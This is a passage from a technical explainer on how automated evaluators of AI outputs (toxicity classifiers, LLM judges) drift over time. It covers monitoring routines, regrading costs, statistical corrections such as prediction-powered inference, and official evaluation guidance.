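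The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, scored each model's outputs only once, when it added the model, so different versions of the API had graded different models. Rescoring all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, changed the share of outputs rated toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

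Research papers that copied older scores had the same problem. If a scoring service becomes more lenient, methods tested later have an unfair advantage over baselines copied from older work. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, took its baseline figures from an earlier paper. Rescoring a few months after publication cut UDDIA's score for its most toxic outputs from 33.2% to 23.6%, yet UDDIA looked worse relative to the baselines than it had in the paper.

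Jigsaw's Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with migration. After the closure, nobody will be able to reproduce an old score or give a new model a score comparable with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers can compare a successor's scores with these, but the archive does not cover new text or show what earlier versions of the API would have returned.

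Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear version numbers. They point out that OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service's single "latest" name. They also caution that other hosted classifiers may be no better than Perspective, whose faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about theirs.

Hosted LLM judges carry the same risk. During Ayyagari's study, a platform withdrew an older Gemini model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge model to affect scores for single answers more than pairwise verdicts. Pairwise grading may therefore reduce the effect of a model change, but regrading is still necessary.

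### When the evaluator stays the same

A frozen evaluator avoids these problems but becomes outdated. Rules for checking mathematics answers reject more correct answers as models get stronger, and a toxicity classifier frozen in 2020 has no training data on slurs coined since then. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats how judges become outdated as a question that standard tests of judges leave out.

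A judge without a reference answer can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose such a judge answers each yes-or-no question itself, gets 84% of them right, and accepts any answer that matches its own. Model A is right on all of those questions and another 4%, so its true accuracy is 88%. Model B is right on the same 84% and another 10%, so its true accuracy is 94%. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so it gives A 96% and B 90%.

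In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge's ranking of models on yes-or-no questions is completely reversed if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models do not meet this condition exactly. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. Still, a judge that once ranked models well can stop doing so merely because newer models are better than it is.

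### A monitoring routine

The routine below checks for both kinds of drift. Its sample sizes are examples, and an operator would adjust them to suit the decision at stake.

1. Keep records. The operator stores the evaluator's version, prompt, settings and thresholds, and every graded output with its verdict. Nobody can regrade outputs that no longer exist.
2. Rerun fixed test items. The operator grades the same 300 items every week and whenever a new model joins the benchmark. With a rule or a small classifier, any changed verdict suggests that the code, the weights or the hardware has changed. If an update alters 1% of verdicts, 300 items have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
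3. Draw a random audit sample. Each month, people grade 250 recent items without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The operator then calculates recall and specificity.
4. Split the errors by subgroup, such as graded model, task or language. One study found that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, a difference that an average over mostly English text would hide.
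5. Act on triggers chosen in advance, for example when recall for one model is clearly lower than for the others.
6. Regrade old results after any change that affects scores. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every earlier model if the results on the fixed items shift. If that is impossible, they would mark the old scores as outdated or remove them.

An LLM judge needs a different trigger in step 2 because its verdicts vary even when nothing has changed. The operator can measure this variation by running the fixed items several times on one day. If 2% of verdicts normally flip, a set of 500 items will produce about 10 flips, and 20 or more would be a clear warning. The set should include close cases, since those are the most likely to flip.

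Fixed items can show that an evaluator has changed, but measuring its current accuracy requires an audit sample drawn at random from current work. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, makes the same distinction for models. It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

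The verdicts on the fixed items and the audit results together point to the cause of a drop in accuracy. If the verdicts on the fixed items have changed, the operator can return to the evaluator's old version or test the new one as a new evaluator. If those verdicts are unchanged but the audit finds more errors, the answers being judged have probably changed, and the operator has to extend the rule, retrain the classifier or reset the cascade's threshold. The operator should keep some audit labels out of retraining, because labels used to train the new version cannot fairly test it.

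Subgroup checks need more labels than step 3 provides. If 250 audited answers come equally from ten models, each model has 25, of which perhaps 20 are correct. A recall of 86% estimated from those 20 would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The operator can combine several months of labels or concentrate on the models whose ranking matters. In safety monitoring, harmful items are so rare that a random sample of this size will usually contain none, so the operator has to add items that scored just below the threshold and plant some known harmful ones.

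The audit labels also have to be independent of the evaluator. Developers used Perspective to filter training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hid Perspective's errors, because a model that had learned its biases scored well on benchmarks built with it.

An operator who regrades has to update everything that depends on the evaluator. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring the models' replies but keeping the prompts' old labels made the models look less toxic than rescoring both replies and prompts did.

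### What monitoring costs

The table shows the estimated cost of regrading 100,000 archived answers and what a repair requires. The LLM prices are what Grayzel paid to grade mathematical proofs, so shorter answers should cost less.

| Evaluator | Regrading 100,000 answers | Repair after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Minutes of processor time | A programmer edits and tests the code |
| Program judge | About 4 minutes, at PAJAMA's speed | A language model writes new programs, for a few dollars |
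| Encoder classifier | Under 6 hours on a laptop | New labels and a few GPU hours |
| Activation probe | Almost nothing with stored activations, otherwise another pass through the monitored model | New labels, and retraining whenever the monitored model is replaced |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B | $160 | A new prompt and a new accuracy check |
| LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7 | $16,200 | A new prompt and a new accuracy check |
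| Cascade | The first stage, plus the large judge's price for each escalated answer | Repair of the faulty stage, then new labels to reset the threshold |

The human audit costs the same whichever evaluator is in use. RAND paid its human graders about $6.40 per essay. At that rate, auditing 250 items a month costs $1,600, or about $19,000 a year, which is more than the cost of regrading the whole archive with Claude Opus 4.7. A cheap evaluator therefore saves little on monitoring unless the operator regrades often or handles many more answers. Its practical advantage is that the operator can regrade everything after each change without worrying about the cost.

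### Correcting a reported score

Solving Fiedler's equation for the true accuracy gives a way to correct an evaluator's scores without changing the evaluator:

true accuracy = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The checker in the opening example has a recall of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.965. Correcting its reported 69.5% for these rates gives (0.695 + 0.965 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.965 − 1) = 0.66 / 0.825 = 0.80, the true accuracy.

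The correction works only if the error rates are up to date. Suppose a new model is also right 80% of the time, but writes its answers in a notation that lowers the checker's recall to 0.80. The reported score is 64.7%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 74.2%, almost six points too low. The audit therefore has to measure error rates for each model.

The division also magnifies noise. A one-point error in the reported score becomes 1.2 points when the denominator is 0.825 and 11 points when it is 0.09, as it was for one of Fiedler's judges on Gemma's answers.

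*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship to pass-or-fail decisions. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and then moves the pass mark. Suppose a model may fail on at most 5% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 3% of good outputs. If the model fails on exactly 5%, the judge would flag 0.03 + (0.90 − 0.03) × 0.05, or 7.35% of outputs, so the operator should compare the flagged share with 7.35%, not 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses both error rates in its estimate, and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

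### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated verdicts with a few human labels, and does not need recall or specificity. In the form that Dorner and colleagues describe,

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled answers,

where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. Suppose the checker grades 100,000 answers and accepts 69.5%. People then grade a random 250 of them. They accept 28 that the checker rejected and reject 2 that it accepted, so the average difference is 26 / 250, or 0.104. The estimate is 0.695 + 0.104, or 79.9%.

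This estimate has no systematic error, however biased the evaluator is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being graded. A weighted version combines it with the plain average of the human labels, giving the evaluator less weight when its verdicts predict those labels poorly. With the best weight, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the average of the human labels alone.

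The table compares approximate 95% margins of error for the checker in this example, using 250 human labels each time.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.0 points |
| Correction by recall and specificity, both estimated from these labels | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±3.5 points |
| Half the labels from accepted answers, half from rejected ones | ±2.9 points |

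In the last row, people grade 125 accepted and 125 rejected answers. The operator multiplies the share of correct answers in each group by that group's share of all answers, then adds the two results. This works well here because 37% of the checker's rejections are wrong but only 1% of its acceptances are, so the operator learns very little from most of the labels for accepted answers in a purely random sample.

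The correction by recall and specificity hardly improves on the human labels. But it lets an operator reuse error rates from an earlier audit, even if the new model gets a different share of answers right. The other methods need fresh labels for every model, but they don't depend on the error rates staying the same.

### How much labelling an evaluator can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far such methods can reduce the need for human labels. They prove that, with random sampling and accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

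1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the true labels. Adding more automated verdicts cannot raise this limit. For the checker above, ρ² is 0.51 and the limit is about 2.1, so 250 labels are worth at most about 510.

Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if an evaluator's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model's answers. Such an evaluator can at most halve the number of labels needed. This limit applies even to an evaluator with a 95% agreement rate if the graded model is right at least 95% of the time.

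The same evaluator therefore saves less labelling as models improve. If its recall and specificity stay the same, the limit is 3.2 for a model that is right 50% of the time, 2.1 at 80% and 1.5 at 90%.

Real savings were often smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are all old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

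The limit is much higher when grading is easier than answering. If the evaluator makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the graded model, the limit rises to 2 / ε. Suppose an encoder with a reference answer gets 5% of verdicts wrong and the graded model gets 20% of answers wrong. Then ε is 0.25, and the encoder could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of eight. A small evaluator with a reference can therefore save more human work than a large judge that has to solve the problem itself. Dorner and colleagues suggest that sampling separately from different groups of items might also get around the limit, but in their tests this seldom gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

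### What official guidance asks for

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to weigh rule-based graders against graders whose verdicts can vary, and to check automated scores against human judgements. It suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make an LLM judge's results more reliable. It also advises evaluators to keep logs of the judge's assessments alongside logs of the model being tested, to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings, and to use the same grader for every model they compare.

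*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) recommends periodic human review but gives no interval or sample size. The Institute describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. It is written for outside organisations that test models, and does not cover attacks on safeguards or the special problems of testing agents.

The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document that was still a draft in early December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The agency has since released other drafts, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents one from 24 November, numbered SP 2400-801 in a new series. AI 800-2 is voluntary, and an operator can use it as a checklist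 but should expect details to change while it remains a draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to document settings, track results over time and share transcripts. It also asks NIST to warn that grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark with grading errors, agents that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident because the benchmark marked them wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with the known errors removed, almost every agent's confidence predicted its failures better. An operator who regrades old results should also recalculate any confidence measures.

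According to the Network's summary, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions also hold in the real world, and validating an evaluator only on old answers cannot show this. To check reproducibility, a developer can rerun a stored rule or an open-weight classifier on the stored outputs, but if the provider has changed or withdrawn a hosted judge, only the logs of its verdicts remain.
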